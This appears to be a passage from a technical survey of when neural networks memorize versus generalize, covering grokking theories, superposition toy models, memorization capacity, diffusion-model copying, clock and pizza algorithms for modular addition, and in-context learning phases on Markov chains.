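Each cell contains one network, and all networks of a given design have the same starting weights and the same 368 training pairs out of 529. Chance variation in individual runs is unlikely to produce a smooth boundary across dozens of columns. But different starting weights might shift the whole boundary or change its slope, and we can't tell by how much from a single seed. The training pairs are all those whose difference modulo 23 is one of 16 chosen values, rather than a random sample. This selection gives the data the symmetry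 that the theory relies on.

### Constants fitted to the boundary

The theory supplies the form of each curve on the map of small networks, and Pracher and colleagues fitted the positions to the results:

| Curve | From the theory | From the map |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization to grokking | The integral formula | Four constants |
| Threshold out of reach | Its position, given the same constants | No further constants |
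| Training data no longer fitted | A vertical line | Its position |
| Training unstable | How the limit varies with weight decay | Its position |

The four constants are the starting strength, the threshold, the drive $ay$, and an overall speed factor. Their fitted values are hard to take literally. The starting strength is 0.92818 and the threshold is 0.92849, so the wave would need to grow by only 0.03% to turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one. The speed factor then makes this growth 25 times slower than under the equation alone.

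These numbers also cannot be actual strengths in the kernel. Training becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds roughly 2 divided by the largest strength. A strength of 0.928 would put that limit at about 2.2, but the grokking network described above trained at 2.36, and instability begins near 19 on the map.

The cutoff for reaching the threshold comes out at a weight decay of 0.0007, which is also where the boundary points used in the fit end. The curve may turn upwards there only because the data stop, so the cutoff may not be an independent prediction, even though it has no constant of its own.

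Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these quantities from the boundary rather than measuring them, and that the fit doesn't determine how much the kernel grows. The map therefore tests how grokking time depends on learning rate and weight decay, but not whether a wave in the kernel has to reach a certain strength before the network generalizes, or what that strength is.

A stronger test would be to measure $\Lambda$ throughout training in a few networks, estimate $a$ from its growth, and record the value of $\Lambda$ when test accuracy rises. Those measurements would fix all the constants in the formula, which could then predict the boundary for the remaining networks without further fitting.

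### The same timing without new features

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. It multiplies fixed features of the input by weights and adds up the results, so its kernel never changes. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that it can still grok. With enough data, more weights than training examples, and weak enough weight decay, it fits the training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before it generalizes.

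A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the right answer is always zero, and the only training example has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Training quickly brings $w_1$ and the training error close to zero. Fitting the example doesn't change $w_2$, whose random starting value makes the prediction wrong for any input where $x_2$ isn't zero. Only weight decay shrinks $w_2$, multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.0001, $w_2$ takes about 23,000 updates to shrink tenfold, and halving the weight decay doubles that time.

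The same thing happens with more weights, as Xu and colleagues found when they used the same two settings with 100 examples and 1,000 weights. Their bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 updates, and the measured times followed the bound as the weight decay varied. In a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, the delay also grew as weight decay fell.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the linear case exactly for training with momentum, in which each update continues part of the previous one. If $\beta$ is the part that continues, the delay is proportional to

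$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Kim also worked out which combinations of weights cause the delay. In one example with 60 weights and 8 training examples, the training data determine 8 combinations. Another 12 affect predictions only for new inputs, and the remaining 40 affect no predictions. Weight decay shrinks all 52 undetermined combinations at the same slow rate, but only the 12 that affect predictions for new inputs delay generalization.

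The delay also depends on how the software applies weight decay. If it shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the penalty to the loss, momentum no longer speeds up the shrinking. At $\beta = 0.95$ this makes the delay about 20 times longer, so two researchers with identical settings but different implementations could draw the boundary in very different places.

Kim then trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it followed the formula closely, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes, where exact proportionality gives 1. Kim tested only one architecture with one random start. Still, a theory with fixed features predicted the timing of grokking in a neural network doing modular addition, the task Pracher and colleagues used as evidence for feature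 learning.

The two theories agree because they share a timescale. Once a network has fitted its training data, only weight decay and the small error it maintains still change the weights. Whatever has to happen before the network generalizes then takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta\lambda$, whether that is leftover weights fading, new features growing, or a shift to a more efficient circuit. If training stops after $T$ updates, any of these processes gives a boundary of the form $\eta \propto 1/(\lambda T)$. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that this timing alone can't distinguish feature learning from fixed features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two stages in more general terms, as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

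The strong-decay side of the map is no more decisive. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) calculates the error that weak weight decay leaves in a linear model with more examples than inputs. This error is larger on new data than on the training data, by a factor of 100 when there are 10 examples for every 9 inputs. As weight decay rises, the model falls below a fixed accuracy on new data before it does on its training data. The spectral theory also predicts that generalization fails before fitting does.

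Levi and colleagues drew phase diagrams of grokking time for linear models, with weight decay, the number of outputs, and the ratio of inputs to examples as axes. They count a prediction as correct when its error is below a cutoff. The training error falls below the cutoff before the test error does, but nothing special happens in the model when the test error crosses it. They conclude that the late rise in accuracy need not mean a change from memorizing to understanding.

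The delay in their model doesn't always come from weight decay. With more examples than inputs, it exists without any, and depends mainly on $\rho$, the number of inputs divided by the number of examples:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, cutting the number of examples from 2,000 to 1,111 makes the delay about 80 times longer. The timescale set by weight decay appears only when there are more inputs than examples, as in the ridge regression proof. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that grokking also occurs in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use neural networks.

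### Looking inside the network

A linear model and a feature-learning network can have the same boundary, but a linear model's kernel stays fixed during the delay, so the simplest way to tell them apart is to check whether the kernel changes after the network has fitted its training data. Pracher and colleagues tracked the kernel of a network learning addition modulo 97. A wave pattern in it kept getting sharper between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time. This rules out a purely linear account of that network, but the change in the kernel might not be why the network generalizes. The measurement also doesn't give the growth in $\Lambda$, because the researchers rescaled the kernel to bring out its pattern.

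Kim's experiment on addition modulo 17 comes closer to comparing the explanations. At update 2,000, after the network had fitted its training data but long before it generalized, Kim identified the combinations of weights that affected only unseen pairs. If the features had stayed fixed, the fading of those combinations should have accounted for the fall in test error, but they faded several times too slowly. Kim takes this as a sign of continued feature learning, so the linear theory predicted the timing correctly even though its mechanism couldn't fully explain the fall in error. This is probably the clearest evidence that predicting the boundary correctly doesn't establish a theory's mechanism, though it comes from a single run.

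Changing the kernel directly is another way to test the spectral theory. If the theory is right, a network whose kernel already contains the right waves should generalize sooner. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, giving both networks in each pair the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra term in its loss that pulled its kernel towards that of a separately trained teacher network. On average, the networks with the extra term reached 50% test accuracy at update 13,528, compared with 20,200 for the others.

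With 40 pairs, the speed-up is clear and persisted long after the extra term was gone, but its cause is less certain. The extra term acts on the whole kernel and may change other parts of the network. The teacher's kernel may also contain information about the task, such as which answers are neighbours on the circle. Repeating the experiment with the teacher's answers shuffled would help identify the cause, since the kernel would have the same overall structure but the wrong waves.

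In Kim's 60-weight model, 12 combinations of weights affect only new inputs. The linear theory predicts that shrinking them to a tenth of their size would bring generalization forward by about 1,100 updates, without changing any prediction on the training data. Experiments on that model matched the predicted shift almost exactly, but Kim leaves open whether the same holds in nonlinear networks. Researchers could try shrinking such combinations and, separately, strengthening the right waves in one network. The first intervention should shift the grokking time by the predicted amount if features are fixed, whereas the second should matter more if new features cause generalization.

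*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks with a fixed kernel need a constant fraction of all possible pairs to learn modular addition, whatever the modulus, while networks that leave the lazy regime can learn it from a much smaller fraction. Generalizing from a small and shrinking share of the pairs as the modulus grows would therefore also be evidence of feature learning. The maps of Pracher and colleagues use 70% of the pairs at a single modulus, so they can't provide this evidence.

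### Grokking as a first-order transition

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) remove training time as a variable by adding random noise to every training step and letting the network run until its weights settle into a stable probability distribution. They vary the strength of the noise, the number of examples and the width of the network.

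Their order parameter $\Phi$ measures how closely a single neuron's weights match a useful feature of the task, such as one frequency in modular addition. Its probability is roughly

$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where $d$ is a large number that grows with the size of the problem. Neurons therefore gather where $S$, which plays the part of the free energy, is lowest. With a lot of noise or little data, the lowest point is at $\Phi = 0$, where neurons ignore the feature. With less noise or more data, another low point forms away from zero and eventually becomes just as deep. The two points swap places without merging, which makes the transition first-order.

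As the noise falls, some neurons pick up the feature before others. The first ones to do so reduce the remaining error, which leaves less error to drive the rest to pick it up. Similarly, when steam condenses in a closed container, the first droplets lower the pressure, which keeps the rest of the steam from condensing. The network is then in a mixed phase, in which only some neurons have the feature. The rest pick it up only after the noise drops further.

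For addition modulo 401 with 1,000 hidden neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at 0.175. The error falls by 30% between these values. They found both values by solving an equation, without fitting constants to trained networks, so theory determines more of this boundary than of the spectral theory's boundary.

Most of the evidence from trained networks comes from a different task, learning a cubic polynomial. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the change near a noise variance of 0.18 was sharper at larger sizes, as expected of a phase transition. For modular addition, they note that the predicted weights have the same wave form as those in earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. This supports the predicted type of solution but not the two predicted noise values.

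The theory replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all inputs to make the calculation possible. This removes the difference between training and test error, so the theory predicts when useful features appear but not how long a network memorizes before it generalizes. A gap between the two errors does appear in the paper's experiments with finite datasets.

A sudden rise in accuracy fits both this theory and the spectral one, in which the features grow smoothly. Bi and colleagues make the general point that delayed generalization and sharp internal change don't imply any particular type of transition. The states of individual neurons near the boundary would be more informative, because a first-order transition should split them into two separate groups, while smooth growth need not. Longer training would also help, because the memorization boundary in the spectral theory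 moves in proportion to $1/T$, whereas a boundary between equilibrium states should stop moving once training has reached equilibrium.

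## When does a network store examples instead of features?

Most of the evidence on memorization so far comes from measuring accuracy or the size of a network's weights. The toy model of superposition is small enough to show how a network stores a memorized example. Elhage and colleagues trained it on fresh inputs at every step, so it had nothing to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained almost the same model on fixed training sets of different sizes.

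### Polygons of examples

Their main network had 10,000 features and a two-dimensional hidden layer. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so examples had ten active features on average, and the researchers rescaled every example to length 1. They trained with a weight decay of 0.01 for 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set. Then they plotted the features' directions in the hidden layer, along with the training examples' hidden vectors, $h = Wx$.

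With few examples, the feature directions are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors form a regular polygon with one corner per example. Each of $T$ examples then occupies $2/T$ of a dimension. With many examples, five of the features form a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. In between, neither the feature directions nor the hidden vectors form a recognizable shape.

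The ReLU and the biases let a polygon hold many examples. Suppose there are at least four examples and no feature is active in more than one of them, so the examples are perpendicular to one another. Let their hidden vectors have length $r$ and be evenly spaced around a circle.

1. When the input is example A, the network also produces an unwanted output for the features of every other example B, in proportion to $h_A \cdot h_B = r^2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two hidden vectors.
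2. The largest unwanted outputs come from A's neighbours on the polygon, at an angle of $2\pi/T$. Negative biases just large enough to cancel these push all the others to zero or below, and the ReLU removes whatever is negative.
3. The same biases reduce A's own output to $r^2(1 - \cos(2\pi/T))$ times the right values. The network therefore reconstructs A perfectly if $r^2 = 1/(1 - \cos(2\pi/T))$.

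The vectors have to get longer as the polygon gains corners, from a length of 1.2 for five examples to 2.7 for twelve and 22.5 for a hundred. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of perpendicular examples this way. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples and fell steeply in the middle range.

### The sparsest possible features

Features can share dimensions with little interference if they are rarely active together. A feature that stands for a single training example is active on only one input, and never at the same time as another feature of this kind, so it is as sparse as a feature in the training set can be. Henighan and colleagues point out that this makes superposition a far more efficient way to memorize than giving each example its own neuron.

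A small training set also contains little information about the true features. In 100 examples, only about 950 of the 10,000 features appear, and 95% of those appear once. If ten features each occur once, all in the same example, nothing in the data shows that they are ten features rather than one.

### Where the test loss peaks

The researchers trained networks on four random training sets of each size and averaged their test losses. The average peaked between the sizes that produced polygons of examples and those that produced the pentagon of features. This is double descent in the number of training examples, so over part of the range more data increased the test loss.

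Every example has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. The peak was about 1.01, slightly worse than that. The networks that learned features weren't much better, because five features out of 10,000 account for an average of 0.05% of an example's squared length. Storing them perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.0005. These networks generalize in the sense that they store real features, but they reconstruct almost none of a new example.

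Henighan and colleagues also mapped test loss against the number of examples and the number of hidden dimensions. The map has regions where more data raises the loss and regions where a wider layer does. In networks with four hidden dimensions, a weight decay of 1 removed the peak in test loss, while weaker weight decay or longer training made it higher.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the two-dimensional results and found the same three ranges, but with different boundaries. The middle range began at about 100 examples instead of 700 and ended at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. The highest test loss was 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor the original researchers could find the cause of these differences, so the pattern seems more reliable than the exact boundaries.

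Jermyn also tested two explanations for how large the training set must be before networks learn features. The first was that weight decay limits how long the hidden vectors can grow. Stronger weight decay should then make networks switch to features at smaller training sets, but it did not. The second was that a network can tell features apart only after they recur in different combinations. The switch should then depend on how often each feature appears in the training set, which is $T(1-S)$ times on average. Networks with very different sparsities did switch at about the same value, roughly ten appearances per feature, though the match was less close in networks with more dimensions.

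A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) complicates this result. Jermyn, Chris Olah and Henighan trained the model with a variety of learning rates and found that the messy middle range was partly a failure of training. The memorizing solution has the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times. There the feature solution's loss curve crosses below it in a first-order transition. Training may therefore tend to find the features once each has appeared ten times, well before the feature solution has the lower loss.

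The memorizing solution also changes as the training set grows. Any two examples have about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so in a training set of 1,000, each example overlaps with about ten others. Exact polygons no longer work, and the network starts to store clusters of examples that share features. A cluster is something between an example and a feature, so the solutions on either side of the jump differ less than the polygons and pentagons suggest.

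### Predicting the boundary from capacity

One simple theory is that a network memorizes examples until it is full. The boundary would then be at a dataset size equal to the network's capacity divided by the information in each example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured that capacity in bits.

One study trained transformers on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704 bits. A network that predicts its training sequences well allows them to be encoded in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount it has memorized.

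As the training sets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The plateau was roughly proportional to network size, averaging about 3.5 bits per parameter and ranging from 2.9 to 3.9 across networks. Storing the parameters at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83. For comparison, Gardner's limit of two random labels per weight is two bits per weight.

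One of these networks had 6.86 million parameters and stored 3.65 bits in each. The theory puts its boundary at

$$\frac{6{,}860{,}000 \times 3.65}{64 \times 11} \approx 35{,}600 \text{ sequences}.$$

The network should be able to memorize all of a training set of 20,000 sequences, but only about half of the information in a set of 71,000. Reaching the plateau also depends on the training budget. Networks trained on the largest sets, with 4 and 8 million sequences, ended below it, and Morris and colleagues expect they would have memorized more with longer training.

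On real text, networks can also save bits by learning patterns that many sequences share. The test loss got worse as the training set approached the network's capacity and improved rapidly beyond it. The improvement began at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the network. At that point, the 6.86-million-parameter network would have room for about 250 bits per sequence, or four per token. This is plausible, since text is much more predictable than random tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a network without room for every sequence has to share information between them. They call this the start of grokking, although it comes from adding data rather than training for longer.

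The same estimate can be applied to the toy model, which has 30,000 parameters, two weights and one bias per feature. At 3.6 bits each, they would hold 108,000 bits. Specifying which ten features are active in an example takes about 110 bits, ignoring their values, so the network would be full at about 1,000 examples, close to where the polygons break down. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the 3.6 figure comes from transformers and overlaps between examples explain the breakdown without involving capacity.

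Capacity predicts memorization less well in modular arithmetic, where networks with more capacity than they need to memorize the training pairs can still generalize without delay. Song and Ye used a similar method and measured 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure for random tokens, so researchers need to measure the constant for each kind of network and task. For division modulo 113, the answers to half of the pairs contain about 43,000 bits, which should take about 55,000 parameters to memorize. The smallest networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy on both training and test pairs had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they had learned something more compact than a list of answers.

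In those experiments, capacity better predicted how fast a network memorizes. On random labels, the number of epochs needed to memorize the data depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of capacity the data would fill, and was close to $12.1\,e^{11.1f}$. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs, but filling half takes about 3,100. A network may therefore have enough capacity to memorize its training data and still not do so before training stops.

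### Diffusion models copy late

Training time matters even more in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The network learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss could only reproduce its training images, because its denoising steps would always lead back to one of them. A diffusion model can make new images only if training stops early enough or if the network can't represent the solution with the lowest loss.

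Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For a network with 4 million parameters, two times stood out:

- Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. This is the generalization time, $\tau_{\text{gen}}$.
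- Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. This is the memorization time, $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, which comes to about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000.

With more than about 330 training images, a network starts making good images before it starts copying, so stopping training between those two times gives good images without copying. The boundary between copying and not copying therefore depends on how long the network trains. It is near 330 images after 100,000 steps and near 2,700 after 800,000. Bonnaire and colleagues drew this boundary for three stopping times on a map of dataset size against network size, and it moved towards larger datasets each time. They expect it to stop moving where the network is too small to fit the details of every training image. In a simplified model they solved, which has fixed random features, this happens when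 there are more examples than features.

Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both times, so wider networks start copying sooner. But the dataset size at which the two times are equal hardly changed between 1 and 16 million parameters. Pham (2026) reports in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that wider networks still memorize at larger training set sizes. The two results are compatible if the networks trained for similar lengths of time, because the wider ones would then have been further past the point where copying starts.

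Copying began later with larger training sets even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole set in every update. After a given number of steps, every network had then seen each of its images equally often, so less frequent exposure to each image can't explain the delay.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) explain the delay in memorization by how much each image contributes to the training loss. Structure that many images share keeps its weight in the average loss as the dataset grows, but the detail around one image has a weight of only $1/n$ in a set of $n$ images, so fitting it takes about $n$ times as long. They derive this as a lower bound on memorization time for networks with a fixed kernel. In their experiments, small networks that learn new features showed the same scaling with $n$.

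They also trained networks with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The training time before copying began was again roughly proportional to the number of images. After 262,144 steps, about 1% of the generated images were copies with the largest training set, compared with 100% with the smaller ones. When the researchers stopped training on the largest set as memorization began, they found no copies.

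Limited capacity can't explain this. Uncompressed, the 16,384 images take up about 400 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could hold 1.8 billion bits. Even if that estimate is several times too high for this design, the network probably had room for every image.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same starting noise. The images were nearly identical until the networks began to memorize, and then each network's images drifted towards its own training set. What the networks learned before memorizing therefore hardly depended on which faces they had seen.

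Stopping training early doesn't guarantee full generalization. In a third experiment, networks learned strings from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules, and needed about 4,096 strings to learn it completely. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying its training data, while one trained on 16,384 produced valid new strings long before it began to copy. Favero and colleagues summarize this in a phase diagram of training time against dataset size, with regions for partial generalization, full generalization and memorization.

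Longer training usually shrinks the memorization region in phase diagrams of grokking, but it enlarges that region in diffusion models because memorizing gives the lowest training loss there.

*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) found that a network can repeatedly generate the same image even though it isn't in the training set. For example, a network trained on shirts with two sleeves or none repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve. Such images are neither copies nor ordinary new images, and their share peaked between the memorization and generalization regions.

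### Rules and exceptions together

Many tasks require both memorizing and generalizing. Most English verbs form the past tense by a rule, as in "jumped", but a speaker has to memorize that "go" becomes "went".

The toy model of superposition can store both examples and features in the same two dimensions. Jermyn trained it on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network represented the repeated example at one corner of a pentagon and features at the other four. Memorizing an example that appears $R$ times improves the output for about $n(1-S)$ active features each time, where $n$ is the number of features and $S$ is the sparsity. Learning one feature improves one output in about $T(1-S)$ of the $T$ training examples. By this rough calculation, the benefits are equal when $R$ is about $T/n$, whatever the sparsity. For larger values of $T/n$, Jermyn's networks started to memorize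 repeated examples at about $0.4\,T/n$ repeats. For smaller values, they needed more repeats than the calculation predicts.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines generalization and memorization in a solvable model. Each input $x$ is a list of random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label follows a rule, the sign of $w_\star \cdot x$ for a fixed hidden vector $w_\star$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is a coin flip, which represents an isolated fact. The training data doesn't indicate which labels come from the rule.

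This is the classical problem of learning a rule from examples when $\varepsilon = 0$, and Gardner's problem of storing random labels when $\varepsilon = 1$. In between, the training data are the same as for a rule with noisy labels, where a share $\varepsilon/2$ are wrong because half of the random labels agree with the rule. The difference is that the researchers measure both a generalization error on new inputs, where the rule gives the right answer, and a memorization error on the facts from the training set. A network that always applied the rule would get every new input right but only half of the facts.

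If memorization and generalization are measured with separate errors, each has its own boundary, and the regions where a network does well on each can overlap. Doshi and colleagues found such an overlap, a coexistence phase, in networks trained with corrupted labels. A map that labels every network either "memorizing" or "generalizing" cannot show this overlap.

Whether one network can both generalize and memorize facts as well as possible depends on its design. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which learn with fixed features. With enough spare capacity and almost no regularization (a penalty on large weights, like weight decay), the nonlinear ones can fit every label, including the facts. Some regularization often improves performance on new inputs, but the network then no longer fits some of the facts. For kernel regression with squared error, many kernels reach the best possible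 generalization error once the regularization is tuned, but far fewer do so while also fitting every fact.

On a similar task built from CIFAR-10 images, methods with fixed kernels showed the same trade-off. Deeper networks that learn their own features showed a much weaker one and generalized better while still recalling the facts.

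## Can a phase be defined by the algorithm inside?

Two networks can both add perfectly modulo 59 using different algorithms. A phase diagram based on accuracy would put them in the same phase, so some researchers define phases by algorithm instead.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which computes how much weight to give each input. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always had equal weight. Both networks learned to add and placed the numbers on circles, as in the Fourier circuit.

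Zhong and colleagues call the Fourier circuit the clock algorithm. It has to multiply values for $a$ by values for $b$, and adjustable attention makes this possible. The network with fixed attention used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm:

1. It averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.
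2. It finds which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, but doubling its angle gives the same result for both sides. ReLU units can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which approaches zero as $a$ and $b$ get closer to being opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 11 + 5 and 12 + 6 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the first factor is only 0.027.

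Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited the pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the clock network got them all right.

### Measuring the difference

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two measurements:

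- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors first, so both changes have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The pizza network scored 99% and the clock network 33%.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. It is the average spread of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

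They then trained networks between the two designs by mixing ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions. At a width of 128, networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock. When the researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512, the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues did not derive the boundary, but they suggest that widening the network makes its linear layers more capable and helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

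The boundary is probably a crossover. Its position comes from a curve fitted to the classified runs, and some networks near it may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

The map also leaves out most of the networks, because it includes only those that reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

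### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the signals entering the hidden neurons, grouping neurons by frequency. Each neuron receives approximately

$$\cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi'),$$

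where $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are constants. If the two constants are equal for every neuron, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the first step of the pizza algorithm. In both the pizza network and the clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, as this predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern across hundreds of circuits and conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

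*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared method, at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining frequencies picks out one of them, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders.

A distance irrelevance of 0.17 is far from 0.85, so the map of attention and width does show a real change in how scores depend on the inputs. Whether its two regions contain two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm is. Deleting frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues did to test for the Fourier circuit, can't settle this because both algorithms rely on the same frequencies in the output.

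### Learning a task from the input

The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers, so telling them apart requires looking at scores and gradients. Algorithms that make different predictions are easier to distinguish. One such case is in-context learning, in which a trained network works out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each chain had ten states, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities describes it. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 random tables before training and generated every training sequence from one of them. The network had to predict each state from the ones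 before it, with no label identifying the chain.

Park and colleagues considered four algorithms for this task. Inference algorithms use only the current sequence, while retrieval algorithms also use the chains from training. Either type can use single states (unigrams) or pairs of successive states (bigrams).

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| Unigram inference | By how often each state has occurred in the sequence |
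| Bigram inference | By what has followed the current state earlier in the sequence |
| Unigram retrieval | From the tables of training chains whose long-run frequencies match the sequence |
| Bigram retrieval | From the tables of training chains most likely to produce the transitions in the sequence |

In bigram inference, the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$ is

$$\frac{1 + n_{ij}}{10 + n_i},$$

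where $n_i$ counts the earlier occurrences of $i$ that have a successor and $n_{ij}$ counts how many of those were followed by $j$. If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 came next 11 times, the prediction for 7 is $12/30$, or 40%.

Bigram retrieval makes the best predictions for chains from the training set, because a short sequence is often enough to identify the chain. Bigram inference needs a longer sequence but works as well on new chains as on training chains.

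### Matching networks to algorithms

Park and colleagues used two tests to assign each network to a phase. First, they shuffled the input sequence, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the information in consecutive pairs. If the predictions got much worse, the network was using bigrams. Second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the nearest training chain than to the nearest of an equal number of fresh random chains. If so, it was using retrieval. Together, the tests divided the map into four regions, and in each region the network's predictions were close to those of the expected algorithm.

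They also fitted each network's predictions with a weighted average of the four algorithms. The fit was very close, and worst at the boundaries between phases. Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how performance on new chains rose and fell during training, although the networks always did slightly better than predicted.

A fit like this can only divide the weight among the algorithms on the list, so it can't reveal a good one that nobody thought of. To check whether the fit could reject bad candidates, Park and colleagues added four irrelevant algorithms, such as always predicting the same state, and these received almost no weight.

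### How the map changes

The main map has the number of chains on one axis and the number of training steps on the other. Three rows of it show the order in which the algorithms dominate:

| Training chains | Order during training |
|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| 64 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

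With 64 or more chains, bigram inference appeared after roughly 600 steps, almost regardless of the number of chains. With 64 chains, bigram retrieval began to replace it after about 1,000 steps. With 2,048 chains, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear in about 108,000 steps of training.

This explains why in-context learning can appear and later fade, which other researchers had seen in different tasks. The network is trained only to predict the training chains, and bigram retrieval has the lower loss on those. Retrieval takes longer to learn, perhaps because it is more complex, but once the network mainly uses it, predictions on new chains get worse even as the training loss keeps falling. Park and colleagues tested a network on the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2. During the bigram inference phase it continued the pattern perfectly, but after more training it switched to the most similar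 chain from its training, and its accuracy fell to one third.

Diffusion models also generalize first and memorize later, but they copy individual training images. Here every sequence is new, so the network memorizes chains rather than individual sequences, and this improves its predictions on new sequences from those chains.

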